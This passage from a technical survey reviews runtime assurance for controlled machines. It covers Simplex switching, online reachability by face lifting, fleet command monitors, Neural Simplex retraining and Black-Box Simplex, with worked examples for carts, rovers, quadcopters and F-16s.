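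That choice gets harder as the number of state variables grows. If engineers divide each variable into 100 intervals, a plant with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with four has 100 million. The paper's case study is a skid-steered vehicle, which turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Its position depends on its heading as well as its speed, so a single stopping distance no longer describes which states are safe.

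The computation runs before deployment, so even a long one does not delay the vehicle. An accompanying toolkit generates the sandbox's source code from a model in Simulink and Stateflow, widely used programs for modelling control systems and their modes. According to the paper, the method is more general than earlier ones.

### When a check comes late

All these calculations assume the decision module checks on time. Suppose the vehicle is 12.1 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 10 metres per second. It passes the check, and the next one is due 0.1 seconds later. If that check is delayed until 0.2 seconds after the first and the advanced controller accelerates throughout, the vehicle will be 10 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 11 metres per second, and will need 12.1 metres to stop. It will hit the obstacle at about 4.6 metres per second even though the switching rule was correct.

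In his doctoral dissertation, *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems*, Bak (2013) treats cost and safety as the two obstacles to the wide use of networked machines such as fleets of autonomous farm vehicles. Custom-built hardware can guarantee timing but is extremely expensive. Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) hardware, built from ordinary mass-produced components, is cheaper, but its timing is hard to guarantee. Several processor cores and attached devices share the same memory, so a program may have to wait while another core or a device uses it, and the length of the wait depends on what the others are doing.

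Bak developed methods to reduce interference from attached devices and from other cores. In his dissertation, he uses the F-16 as his example of a system that needs guarantees against such interference. The aircraft is inherently unstable and stays in controlled flight only because its computer makes adjustments dozens of times a second.

### Safety across a fleet

A fleet of vehicles can be unsafe even when each has a correct Simplex architecture, because the instructions they follow may conflict. The dissertation's safety argument therefore has two layers. A filter checks the commands that a central coordinator sends to the vehicles, and a Simplex architecture in each vehicle ensures that it behaves as the filter requires. Bak argues that together they can make the whole system safe without complete formal verification.

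*Using Run-Time Checking to Provide Safety and Progress for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bak, Abdi and colleagues, 2013) develops the filter for networks that may delay messages indefinitely or lose them. Abdi Taghi Abad's master's thesis, *Preserving Safety in Distributed Cyber Physical Systems with Unreliable Communication Channels* (2014), reprints parts of this work and explains the problem with a group of farm vehicles that drive side by side. An operator in the central vehicle orders a detour. If one vehicle receives its new path and its neighbour does not, their paths may cross. Asking each vehicle to confirm receipt does not solve the problem, because the network may lose the confirmation too.

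The filter, which the thesis calls a Runtime Command Monitor, sits between the coordinator's software and the network. It blocks any command that could lead to an unsafe state after any possible delay. Its design rests on a theorem, which states that the fleet is always safe if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The fleet stays safe if no message ever arrives.
2. Whenever a message arrives, the fleet stays safe from then on if no further message arrives.

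The two conditions are sufficient to prevent collisions. If a collision happened before any message arrived, the vehicles had behaved up to then as if the network had been dead from the start. If it happened later, they had behaved as if the network had gone dead just after the last message to arrive before the collision. Each condition rules out a collision in one of these cases. Both conditions are also necessary, because an unreliable network can go dead at any moment.

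Engineers check the first condition at the design stage. The monitor enforces the second while the fleet operates, before it releases each command. It works with the actual command and vehicle paths, so it has far fewer cases to check than a proof that covers every command in advance. But it has to allow for every possible arrival time and, in general, for messages that arrive out of order. A single coordinator simplifies this task, as does numbering the messages so that vehicles ignore old ones.

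### Getting the fleet to its new path

A monitor that blocked every command would keep the vehicles safe on their old paths, but the operator could never change their routes. The coordinator therefore breaks a large change of route into small steps. For each vehicle, it computes the area between the current path and the proposed one and widens it by the size of the vehicle. The vehicle stays in this area whether or not the new path arrives. If no two vehicles' areas overlap, the coordinator sends the new paths. Otherwise it makes the step 10 per cent smaller and tries again. It sends the next set of paths only after every vehicle has reported adopting the current one.

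Abdi Taghi Abad calls such a sequence a chain of compatible actions and proves that the fleet completes it in a finite time if the network eventually delivers every message, a finite chain exists, and each vehicle's own controller reliably steers it towards each new target. Safety does not require the network to deliver any messages.

The team tested the method in a simulator that ran the same control code as real robots but modeled their motion and the network. The vehicles started 500 units apart, and each had a radius of 165 units. With three vehicles and a perfect network, the fleet took 1.9 seconds and 21 messages to adopt its final paths for the nearest of four detours, and 9.8 seconds and 72 messages for the farthest. The monitor's geometric checks rose from 10,368 to 28,800.

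Lost messages slowed the fleet more. For a different detour, the average time rose from 4.9 seconds on a perfect network to 7.3 seconds when the network lost 20 per cent of messages, 13.0 seconds at 40 per cent and 26.8 seconds at 60 per cent. This increase is close to what simple probability predicts. A step succeeds only if both the command and the confirmation get through, which at 60 per cent loss happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of attempts. A vehicle therefore needs about six attempts on average, and the measured time was 5.5 times as long as on the perfect network.

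When every message arrived, adding vehicles barely changed the time, which was 4.85 seconds for three vehicles and 4.90 for eight. With 30 per cent of messages lost, the time rose from 9.0 seconds for three vehicles to 15.0 for eight, because the whole fleet had to wait for the slowest vehicle. If one vehicle stops communicating altogether, the others keep following their current paths and never receive new ones, which Abdi Taghi Abad acknowledges as a weakness.

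The monitor's check assumes that each vehicle stays inside its computed area. The Simplex architecture in each vehicle is meant to keep a bug in the vehicle's own software from breaking this assumption. This works only if each vehicle's safety property is at least as strict as the assumption. A fallback controller that left the area to swerve around an obstacle would protect its own vehicle but might endanger the neighbouring one. Stopping within the area would preserve safety, but the fleet might then wait indefinitely for that vehicle's report.

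The check in the simulated fleet was fairly easy because each area was just the strip between two paths. For machines with more complicated motion, the monitor would have to compute a reachable set before releasing each command, which can take a lot of processing. *Safety and progress for distributed cyber-physical systems with unreliable communication* (2015) therefore moves much of the computation back to the design stage, and demonstrates the approach on simulated vehicles that share a space.

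## Reachability computed while the system runs, 2014 to 2021

Doing the computation at design time keeps the on-board check fast, but engineers must then prepare for every state the plant might enter. At a conference in December 2014, Bak and colleagues presented a decision module that instead computes a reachable set in every control period, starting from the plant's actual state and the command the advanced controller has just proposed. The module considers only one situation at a time, but it must finish before the command is due.

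### The trouble with preparing the rule in advance

The least conservative switching rule accepts a command whenever the fallback controller could recover the plant from the resulting state. The main difficulty is determining which states are recoverable.

Engineers could simulate the fallback controller from every point of a grid and store the results. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, calculated how long this would take for a plant with 11 state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the grid has 10²² points, and at one microsecond per simulation the computation would take 317 million years. A day of computing would allow only about 10 intervals per variable, or steps of 36 degrees for an angle, and a year would allow about 17. Faster computers barely help, because doubling the number of intervals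 multiplies the work by 2,048. Even with a fine grid, the simulations would prove nothing about the states between its points.

Offline reachability covers the states in between, but the results have to fit in the on-board computer's memory. Flow*, a reachability tool for nonlinear systems, describes sets with high-order polynomials. For a biological model with nine variables, its output for ten short time steps took 3 megabytes, or about 300 kilobytes per step, which is more memory than many microcontrollers have.

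The ellipsoid of the 1990s needs only a small matrix, but it leaves out many recoverable states, partly because of its shape. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square that encloses it, and a ball fills 52 per cent of its enclosing cube. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its enclosing box, so an ellipsoid can miss most of a recoverable region that has corners.

The ellipsoid also excludes every state in which the fallback controller would saturate an actuator, meaning command more than it can deliver. This is pessimistic, as the cart from the earlier worked example shows. Suppose the cart is 0.5 metres from the middle and moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. Its fallback controller, u = −x − 2v, commands an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared towards the middle, but the motor can supply only 1. The cart still stops about 0.63 metres from the middle, well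 short of the end of the track at 1 metre, and then returns. The ellipse excludes this state only because the proof behind it assumes that the motor never saturates.

### Leaving the ellipsoid and coming back

Bak and colleagues kept the ellipsoid but gave it a different role. The plant may leave it, as long as the decision module can show that the fallback controller would bring the plant back without breaking a limit on the way. In each control period, the check works as follows:

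1. The module takes the measured state, or a small set of states if the sensors are imprecise.
2. It computes every state the plant can reach during the next control period under the proposed command.
3. From the states at the end of that period, it computes every state the plant can reach under the fallback controller, up to the horizon.
4. It accepts the command if no computed state breaks a limit and, at some moment before the horizon, the whole computed set lies inside the ellipsoid. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

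The online computation only has to cover the time until the plant enters the ellipsoid, because the offline proof covers all later time.

In the earlier example, one period of full outward acceleration took the cart from rest at 0.25 metres to just outside the ellipse, so the older rule, with its safety margin, would have rejected the command. An accurate online computation shows that the fallback controller would return the cart to the ellipse about 0.23 seconds after taking over, using no more than half the motor's maximum, so the system can allow the command.

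The horizon limits the benefit of the new rule. A cart at rest 0.9 metres from the middle can also recover within both limits, but it needs about 2.2 seconds to re-enter the ellipse. With a two-second horizon, the computation ends before it can prove that the cart returns, so the module has to switch.

### Why the combined rule is safe

Bak and colleagues proved that this combination of online and offline methods keeps the plant safe. Their proof uses the usual induction over control periods, but with a larger set of safe states. A state is covered if the fallback controller, taking over in that state, would bring the plant into the ellipsoid without breaking a limit. Every state inside the ellipsoid is covered, which gives the base case for a plant that starts there.

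A successful check shows that the plant will stay within its limits during the period and end it in another covered state. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over while the plant is in a covered state, and every state the plant passes through on its way to the ellipsoid is also covered.

A check can fail because the command is dangerous, because the over-approximation is too coarse to show that the command is safe, or because the computer ran out of time. In all three cases, the fallback controller can still take over safely, because the last successful check already proved that it could. A slow computer therefore makes the system more conservative but not less safe, provided that the handover happens on time.

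The proof also requires a model of the fallback controller as it actually runs. A digital controller updates its command once per period, but in the equations behind the ellipsoid the command changes continuously. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) reprints a paper in which Bak and Johnson address this mismatch. They found that offline tools perform poorly when following every update as a separate jump, because a controller may run hundreds of times a second and the error bounds grow too large. They replaced the periodic controller with a continuous one and added an uncertain input large enough to account for the difference. They demonstrated the method on a Boeing 747's yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swinging.

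### Face lifting

The combined rule needs a reachability program that finishes within a fraction of a control period, and existing tools were not built for this. Bak and colleagues wrote their own, prioritizing speed over accuracy on long horizons. They based it on face lifting, a technique that Thao Dang and Oded Maler published in 1998. Dang's doctoral thesis, *Vérification et synthèse des systèmes hybrides*, presents face lifting as a method for nonlinear plants inspired by earlier work of Mark Greenstreet. Dang approximated reachable sets with orthogonal polyhedra, whose faces are each perpendicular to a coordinate axis. The on-board version instead moves a single box forward in time.

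A box consists of one interval for each state variable. For a car, it could be a position between 0 and 0.1 metres and a speed between 10 and 10.1 metres per second. The box has two faces for each variable, one at each end of the interval. The program moves each face far enough that no possible motion of the plant can get past it.

To do this, it needs a function, supplied by the engineers, that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere inside a given box. Such a function can handle saturation easily. For the cart, it works out the range of −x − 2v over the box and cuts it off at −1 and 1, the limits of the motor. The program then proceeds as follows:

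1. It chooses a desired time step, for example a quarter of a second.
2. For each face, it bounds how fast the states on that face can move, and multiplies by the time step to estimate how far the face will move.
3. It builds a neighbourhood for each face, which is a strip of that width in the direction of movement.
4. It bounds the rates again, this time over the whole neighbourhood, because the plant may speed up on its way through. If the estimated width has doubled, or if a face that seemed to move inwards might move outwards, it rebuilds the neighbourhood and checks again.
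5. It calculates the earliest time at which any face could cross its neighbourhood.
6. It moves all the faces forward to that time and starts again with the new box.

Until the earliest crossing time, the plant cannot have left the area where the bounds hold, so the new box contains every state the plant can reach. To be cautious, the program always moves a face outwards by the greatest distance any state could have travelled, and inwards only by the distance every state must have travelled.

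The rebuilding in step 4 eventually ends, because a rate with a finite upper limit can double only a finite number of times. In the same step, the program keeps a neighbourhood only if the new rate is less than twice the rate used to build it, so no face can cross its neighbourhood in less than half the desired time. With a horizon of two seconds and a desired step of a quarter of a second, the program needs at most 16 advances. The work for each advance typically grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the size of a grid grows exponentially with that number.

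*Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes the program as a standalone C package. It needs no special libraries, recursion (functions that call themselves) or data structures that grow while it runs. This makes it easy to move to a small processor and helps keep its memory use predictable.

### A braking car, computed four times

Suppose a car is between 0 and 0.1 metres along a road and travelling at between 10 and 10.1 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared for two seconds, and there is a wall at 12 metres. The farthest the car can get in that time is

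0.1 + 10.1 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 10.3 metres

so it is safe. The program does not have this formula and has to find out by moving a box.

The program begins with a single two-second step. The car slows throughout the step, but the program uses its highest speed, 10.1 metres per second, as the bound for the whole step. The front face of the box therefore moves 20.2 metres and ends at 20.3 metres, far beyond the wall, so the result is inconclusive.

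The program then starts again with two steps of one second. The car's speed is at most 10.1 metres per second in the first step and at most 5.1 in the second, so the front face ends at 0.1 + 10.1 + 5.1 = 15.3 metres. Each further pass halves the step again:

| Pass | Steps | Length of each step | Computed position after 2 seconds | Wall at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | 0 to 20.3 m | Inconclusive |
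| 2 | 2 | 1 s | 5 to 15.3 m | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 s | 7.5 to 12.8 m | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 8 | 0.25 s | 8.75 to 11.55 m | Safe |
| Exact answer | | | 10 to 10.3 m | Safe |

The error at the front halves with each pass, from 10 metres to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Only the fourth pass proves that the car cannot reach the wall within the two seconds. At the end of that time, the fastest car is still moving at 0.1 metres per second and needs another millimetre to stop. Adding that stopping distance completes the proof, much as the ellipsoid does for the cart.

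An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer early and improves it for as long as time allows. Specialists in real-time computing also call this imprecise computation, and Bak and colleagues cite a 1987 paper on the idea. Here the program keeps halving the step until it runs out of computing time. Every pass gives a set that contains all the reachable states, so one successful pass is enough, however crude it is.

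Each pass has twice as many steps as the one before, so greater precision quickly requires much more computation. The four passes take 15 steps in total, including eight in the last. If the module could compute only ten steps, it would have three inconclusive results and would have to hand control to the fallback controller, although the car was in no danger. A wall at 11 metres would need a fifth pass with 16 steps, which gives a bound of 10.925 metres.

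### The wrapping effect

In the car example, the error disappears as the steps get shorter. Another kind of error, called the wrapping effect, remains however short the steps are. The states that a plant can reach from a box rarely form a box, so the program has to wrap a new box around them. The new box includes some states the plant cannot reach, and the program treats these as reachable when it computes the next step.

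A weight oscillating on a spring without friction shows how much a box can overestimate the set of reachable states. In suitable units, the weight's position and velocity move in a circle around the resting state, so a square of starting states rotates. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. After a full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is at least 535 times as wide as the original square, even with extremely short time steps.

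The growth is exponential, so it is much smaller over shorter horizons. After a quarter of a turn, the box is only about five times as wide as the square. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* calls the method ideal for short horizons because it is simple and fast. A short horizon is often enough for the combined rule, since the plant only has to get back to the ellipsoid, not all the way to rest.

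### A much larger region for the pendulum

Bak and colleagues tested the rule on a model of an inverted pendulum whose motor can saturate. The model's four state variables are the position and velocity of the moving base and the angle and angular velocity of the rod. To compare the rule with the ellipsoid method, they divided the state space into a grid and counted the points at which each would let the advanced controller keep control. The new rule's usable region was 227 per cent larger. They estimated from simulations that the greatest possible improvement was 247 per cent, so the online computation achieved about nine-tenths of the available gain.

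The count measures the size of a region, not how long the advanced controller runs. A controller that keeps the rod almost upright would rarely leave the ellipsoid, so it would gain little. The improvement matters most for a controller that makes large, fast movements or has to recover from a hard push. The result comes from one plant with four variables, and a plant with stronger wrapping or a slower return to the ellipsoid could gain less.

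In the extended version of the paper, published in February 2016, Bak and colleagues describe the region more loosely as over twice as large. They also moved the program from desktop computers to ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, and call this the first demonstration of real-time reachability for hybrid systems on actual embedded platforms. The same algorithm later ran on the one-tenth-scale cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022).

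### Groups of quadcopters

The 2014 method covers one plant at a time. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, extending a 2019 paper) applies face lifting to groups of vehicles, such as quadcopters, that must avoid one another. Every 200 milliseconds, each quadcopter spends 10 milliseconds computing its reachable set for the next two seconds and broadcasts it. The others compare it with their own sets. If the smallest distance between two sets exceeds a threshold, the two quadcopters cannot collide while both sets remain valid. Otherwise, the result is "uncertain".

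A computed set consists of hundreds of boxes, one for each short interval of time. That is too much to send, so each quadcopter sends only the smallest single box that contains them all. The convex hull, a tighter shape, would give fewer false alarms but takes too long to compute. The receiver must allow for the age of the message and for differences between the two clocks, which the team assumed to be accurate to within 3 milliseconds. In one logged case, a quadcopter could rule out a collision with its neighbour for the next 1.645 seconds.

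With eight quadcopters, the whole procedure took 18 to 29 milliseconds on average, well within the control period. Tran and colleagues estimate from these timings that the procedure could handle between 64 and 168 quadcopters. But the estimate uses average times over 100 samples, and single delays can be much longer. Messages took 1 to 3 milliseconds to arrive on average, but one message in their published log took about 66 milliseconds.

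The two-second guarantee also has a gap. As Tran and colleagues describe the algorithm, it assumes the current command stays fixed for the full two seconds, but each quadcopter computes a new command every 200 milliseconds. The computed set is therefore certain to contain the quadcopter's real motion only until the command changes. The combined Simplex rule avoids this problem because it applies the proposed command for one period and then follows the fallback controller, whose behaviour is known.

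The quadcopters in this study detect possible collisions but do not respond to them. Tran and colleagues suggest adding a Simplex architecture to do so, but choosing a fallback is harder for a group of vehicles. The Air Force Research Laboratory report raises the question of what would happen if all the vehicles switched to their fallback controllers at once. Two quadcopters that swerve to avoid each other might move into the same space.

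### From a time budget to a guaranteed deadline

In a hard real-time system, missing a deadline counts as a failure, so engineers have to show before deployment that all the tasks on a processor will always finish on time. This requires an upper bound on each task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can ever take. An average running time is not enough. If the reachability program shares a processor with the fallback controller and overruns, the fallback controller may start late, and the safety argument no longer holds.

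An anytime algorithm does not automatically provide such a bound. In the loop that Tran and colleagues published, the program checks the clock only after it finishes a pass. Suppose the budget is 10 milliseconds and successive passes take 1, 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds. After three passes, 3 milliseconds remain, so the program begins the fourth and finishes 5 milliseconds late. A timer could interrupt the fourth pass and keep the result of the third, but engineers would still have to know how long the first pass can take, because there is no result until it finishes.

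Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, adapted an existing anytime algorithm to provide the missing bound on running time. They showed that a single factor can set both the precision of the result and the maximum number of times the main loop runs. Once that number is fixed, engineers can bound the running time of the whole computation. The program could then select a precision at which the computation is certain to finish in the time left before its deadline.

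On the Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller, the smallest bound obtained on the check's running time was 32.861 milliseconds. A controller could therefore run the check in every period if it issued a command every 50 milliseconds, but not if it issued one every 20. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers about 0.33 metres in 32.861 milliseconds, so the module has to start its prediction from where the car will be when the new command takes effect. The figure comes from a two-page paper on work in progress and applies to one algorithm on one chip. Higher precision would presumably take longer.

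Timing remains the main objection to online reachability. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says the method gives the advanced controller the most freedom but may miss deadlines on embedded computers.

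## Neural controllers and unverified fallbacks, 2019 to 2022

In the Simplex systems of the 1990s, the fallback controller stayed in charge after an override until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. That made sense for software upgrades, because a program with a bug will repeat its mistake until somebody repairs it. It makes less sense for a neural network, which may drive well almost everywhere and only occasionally propose a dangerous command, because a permanent switch gives up all the good driving after one bad command. Engineers can also retrain a network to make the mistake less likely, using the moments just before an override to identify where it needs more training.

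### Giving control back to the network

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) extends the traditional Simplex design with a rule for returning control to the network and a module that retrains the network during operation. The decision module still switches to a verified fallback controller when the network proposes a command that would take the plant out of the recoverable region within one control period.

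They proposed two rules for returning control to the network. Under the first, the decision module simulates the network driving the plant for a number of control periods (ten in their experiments) and returns control only if none of the simulated commands would trigger another override. Under the second, it returns control once the plant is far enough from the states in which overrides happen.

Their simulated rover used the distance rule. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, and it needs 0.2 metres to stop from that speed. It must stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, and a further 0.01 metres allows for anything that protrudes between two sensor beams. At top speed, the fallback controller therefore takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The fallback stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on. The network regains control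 only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can travel at most the additional 0.4 metres in five control periods, so the fallback cannot take over again in the next four.

Safety does not depend on how long the module waits before returning control to the network, because it still checks every command afterward. Returning control too early only leads to another override. The simulation rule is harder to apply to a plant with random disturbances, since one simulated run cannot cover everything that could happen. The one-tenth-scale cars of 2022 used a simple waiting time instead.

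### Learning from commands that never ran

While the fallback controller drives, the network still receives the state and outputs commands, which the plant does not execute. For each command, the retraining module simulates one control period and scores the result. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to adjust the network's weights to increase the expected total score.

For the rover, a command that would trigger an override scores −20,000, and reaching the target scores 10,000. Any other command scores −1 − 20D, where D is the distance to the target in metres, so reaching the target sooner gives a higher total score. The network can learn from the override penalty that a command is dangerous, even though the rover never carries it out.

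Phan and colleagues decided against the simpler approach of training the network on the fallback controller's commands, because the network might learn to drive like the fallback controller and lose its advantage. They also compared two ways of training networks on a simulated pendulum. When a network proposed an unrecoverable command, one method used the safe replacement command as the training example, while the other used the unrecoverable command itself, with a penalty. After a million training steps, they tested the networks from 1,000 starting states. Those trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and those trained with penalties did so in none. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result, probably because a network trained only on replacements never receives a penalty for its own dangerous commands.

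*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarked several such methods. It also found that penalties worked best and that training on the safe command was harmful when the safeguard replaced commands outright.

Training behind a safeguard can also make a network depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers with and without safeguards. In one two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, networks trained behind a Simplex safeguard without penalties for overrides docked in 92 per cent of tests with the safeguard on and 34 per cent with it off. Networks trained with penalties depended on it less, docking in 73 and 46 per cent of tests. In the three-dimensional version, networks trained with penalties did equally well with and without the safeguard. The researchers describe Neural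 Simplex retraining as a further option but did not test it.

### What retraining achieved

Phan and colleagues tested their retrained networks without the safeguard, which would expose any such dependence. The rover's network first had 5 million steps of ordinary training in a field of 12 obstacles. The complete system then made 10,000 runs, and the safeguard overrode the network in 456 of them. The fallback controller was in charge for 70,974 control periods, and the module updated the network once in each. The table gives the results of 1,000 test runs at each stage. A test run ended as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

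| Rover's network | Unrecoverable command | Out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of ordinary training instead | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Phan and colleagues attribute retraining's advantage over ordinary training to its focus on states close to an override, whereas ordinary training starts each run from a random position. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures measure how well the network learned one field. The rover still needs its safeguard because eight of 1,000 runs failed even after retraining.

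The second plant was an artificial pancreas, a pump that delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. An overdose is especially dangerous because the pump cannot remove insulin, so the fallback controller can only switch the pump off. The decision module simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose starts to rise again. If glucose falls too low before then, the state is unrecoverable.

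Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network. On its own, it output an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. They then ran the complete system 10,000 times, and overrides occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the rest. The retrained network output no unrecoverable dose in the same 1,000 tests, and its average score rose from 824 to 2,402. The amount of retraining is unclear because the paper's text describes retraining in 250 runs, but its results table lists only 61 updates.

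Such a poor network left a lot of room for improvement. The simulated patient also followed a simple linear model that had no random variation and covered only the insulin needed between meals. The tests used the same kind of model as the retraining, so they could not show how well the network would work for a patient whose body responds differently. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) addresses this gap between simulation and reality by letting a network keep learning on the real plant. A verified "teacher" controller takes over when necessary and corrects what the network has learned.

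### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Neural Simplex still requires engineers to verify a fallback controller. This is easy for a rover that can brake, but much harder for a group of aircraft that must avoid one another and cannot stop. The ellipsoid method produces a verified controller for linear plants, but no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear ones. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the fallback by introducing the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, which keeps the plant safe even if both controllers are wrong. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines.)

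As in Sha's sorting example, a trusted program checks a result without trusting whatever produced it. The result here is a complete plan instead of a single command, so the decision module can work out where it would take the plant. Each control period has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller builds a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and then brings the plant to safety.
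3. The decision module checks the plan. If it can show that the plan is safe, it stores the plan in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and sends it again in later periods.
5. The plant moves, and the next period begins.

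The small car from the first section, for example, is 2.6 metres from the wall and travelling at 4 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared, and its control period is 0.05 seconds. The network outputs full acceleration, and the fallback controller adds 21 periods of full braking and a final command to stand still. This plan would stop the car after 2.41 metres, 0.19 metres short of the wall, so the module accepts it and the car accelerates for one period.

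The car is now 2.395 metres from the wall and moving at 4.2 metres per second. The network proposes full acceleration again, but even with full braking afterwards the car would need 2.635 metres to stop. The module rejects the new plan and sends the first braking command from the old one. If the fallback controller crashed now, the car would still stop 0.19 metres from the wall, because the remaining commands are already in the module's memory.

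Hobbs and colleagues describe reverting to the most recently computed safe trajectory as a separate school of thought within runtime assurance that requires no assumptions about the backup controller. The main and backup controllers could be one program, since neither needs verification. Mehmood and colleagues kept them separate because a backup controller is easier to design when it does not also have to complete the mission, and because engineers can then use existing controllers for either role.

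### Why two unverified controllers can be safe together

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, set out the proof in an extended version. They describe the plant in discrete steps:

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the state at step i, uᵢ is the command and wᵢ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety requirement and physical limit. A plan is **permanently safe** from a given state if, whatever the disturbances, the plant stays in admissible states while it carries out the plan's commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. A decision module is correct if it accepts only permanently safe plans.

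According to the safety theorem, if the module is correct and starts with a permanently safe plan for the initial state, the plant enters only admissible states, whatever the two controllers propose.

The proof shows by induction that the stored plan is always permanently safe from the current state. This holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds at step i. After the check, the module has either the old plan or a newly accepted one, and both are permanently safe from xᵢ. It sends the first command, and the plant moves to xᵢ₊₁. The rest of the plan must be permanently safe from there. If some disturbance could make it fail, the whole plan could have failed from xᵢ in the same way, which contradicts its permanent safety from xᵢ. If the plan had only one command, the module keeps it, and the definition of permanent safety already covers repeating it forever. The claim therefore holds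 at step i + 1. Since a permanently safe plan can start only from an admissible state, the plant is always in an admissible state.

A second theorem, on transparency, concerns the other aim, avoiding needless overrides. It gives three conditions under which the advanced controller's command reaches the plant at every step:

- Each command it proposes is recoverable, which here means that some permanently safe plan exists for the state that follows.
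- The fallback controller always finds a permanently safe plan that starts with the proposed command if there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan, and no others.

The proof follows the command through one period. Because the command is recoverable, a suitable plan exists. The fallback controller finds one, the module accepts it, and the plan's first command is the one the advanced controller proposed. The last two conditions are ideals, since a real planner will not always find a suitable plan and a real check will not always accept one. Either failure causes a needless override but not an accident.

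### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has a target on the opposite side. They must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use model-predictive control, which repeatedly searches for the best commands over the next ten steps of 0.3 seconds each. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets, and the fallback controller steers them out of the circle. The search does not always find good commands, and the researchers cut it short to produce unsafe controllers.

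In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, and every robot reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units.

Later experiments with crowded circles went less well. Over 20 simulations of 200 steps each, an average of 42 per cent of the robots reached their targets when there were 11, 8 per cent when there were 12, and none when there were 13 or more. The robots did not collide, but they got stuck. If even one pair was at risk of colliding, the module rejected the plan for the whole group, and all the robots followed the stored plan out of the circle. A few steps later the advanced controller regained control and drove them back into the same conflict, and the cycle repeated.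 Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which a system keeps running without making progress.

Their remedy, command blending, tries to switch only some of the robots to the stored plan. When the module rejects a plan, it replaces one robot's part with that robot's part of the stored plan and checks the mixture, repeating this with other robots until a mixture passes. In the worst case it uses the complete stored plan, which is known to be safe. With blending, 99 per cent of the robots succeeded in groups of 12, 94 per cent in groups of 13 and 59 per cent in groups of 16. But the module may have to run several checks in each period.

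Overrides can also be unnecessary because the check assumes that the fallback controller takes over after a single command. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, examined a related method with this rule. A plan that switches to the fallback controller immediately may fail even though switching a few seconds later would succeed. In their simulation, a robot had to get through a corridor repeatedly swept by a faster obstacle, with a side pocket as its only shelter. Under the one-step rule, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, which tries many switching times and picks the latest safe one, the robot reached its goal and the main controller was in charge 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent under the one-step rule. Black-Box Simplex could use the same idea, because its fallback controller may fill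 the rest of the plan with any commands, including more of the advanced controller's, but it would need a way to predict those.

### Fifteen F-16s through one point

In the second case study, simulated F-16s start evenly spaced around a circle and fly towards its centre at the same altitude and at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller steers each aircraft straight to the far side, so they would all collide in the middle. The decision module chooses new commands every two seconds.

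The fallback controller comes from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed the original table of recommended turns, which took up hundreds of gigabytes, into neural networks. There were good reasons to distrust it in the case study, because the compression loses information and engineers had mostly analysed the system with two aircraft, but in the case study it ran for every pair in a larger group. The networks were also built on the assumption that an aircraft starts turning at once, but an F-16 has to roll first. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later showed that the compressed networks are unsafe when they steer an aircraft over time.

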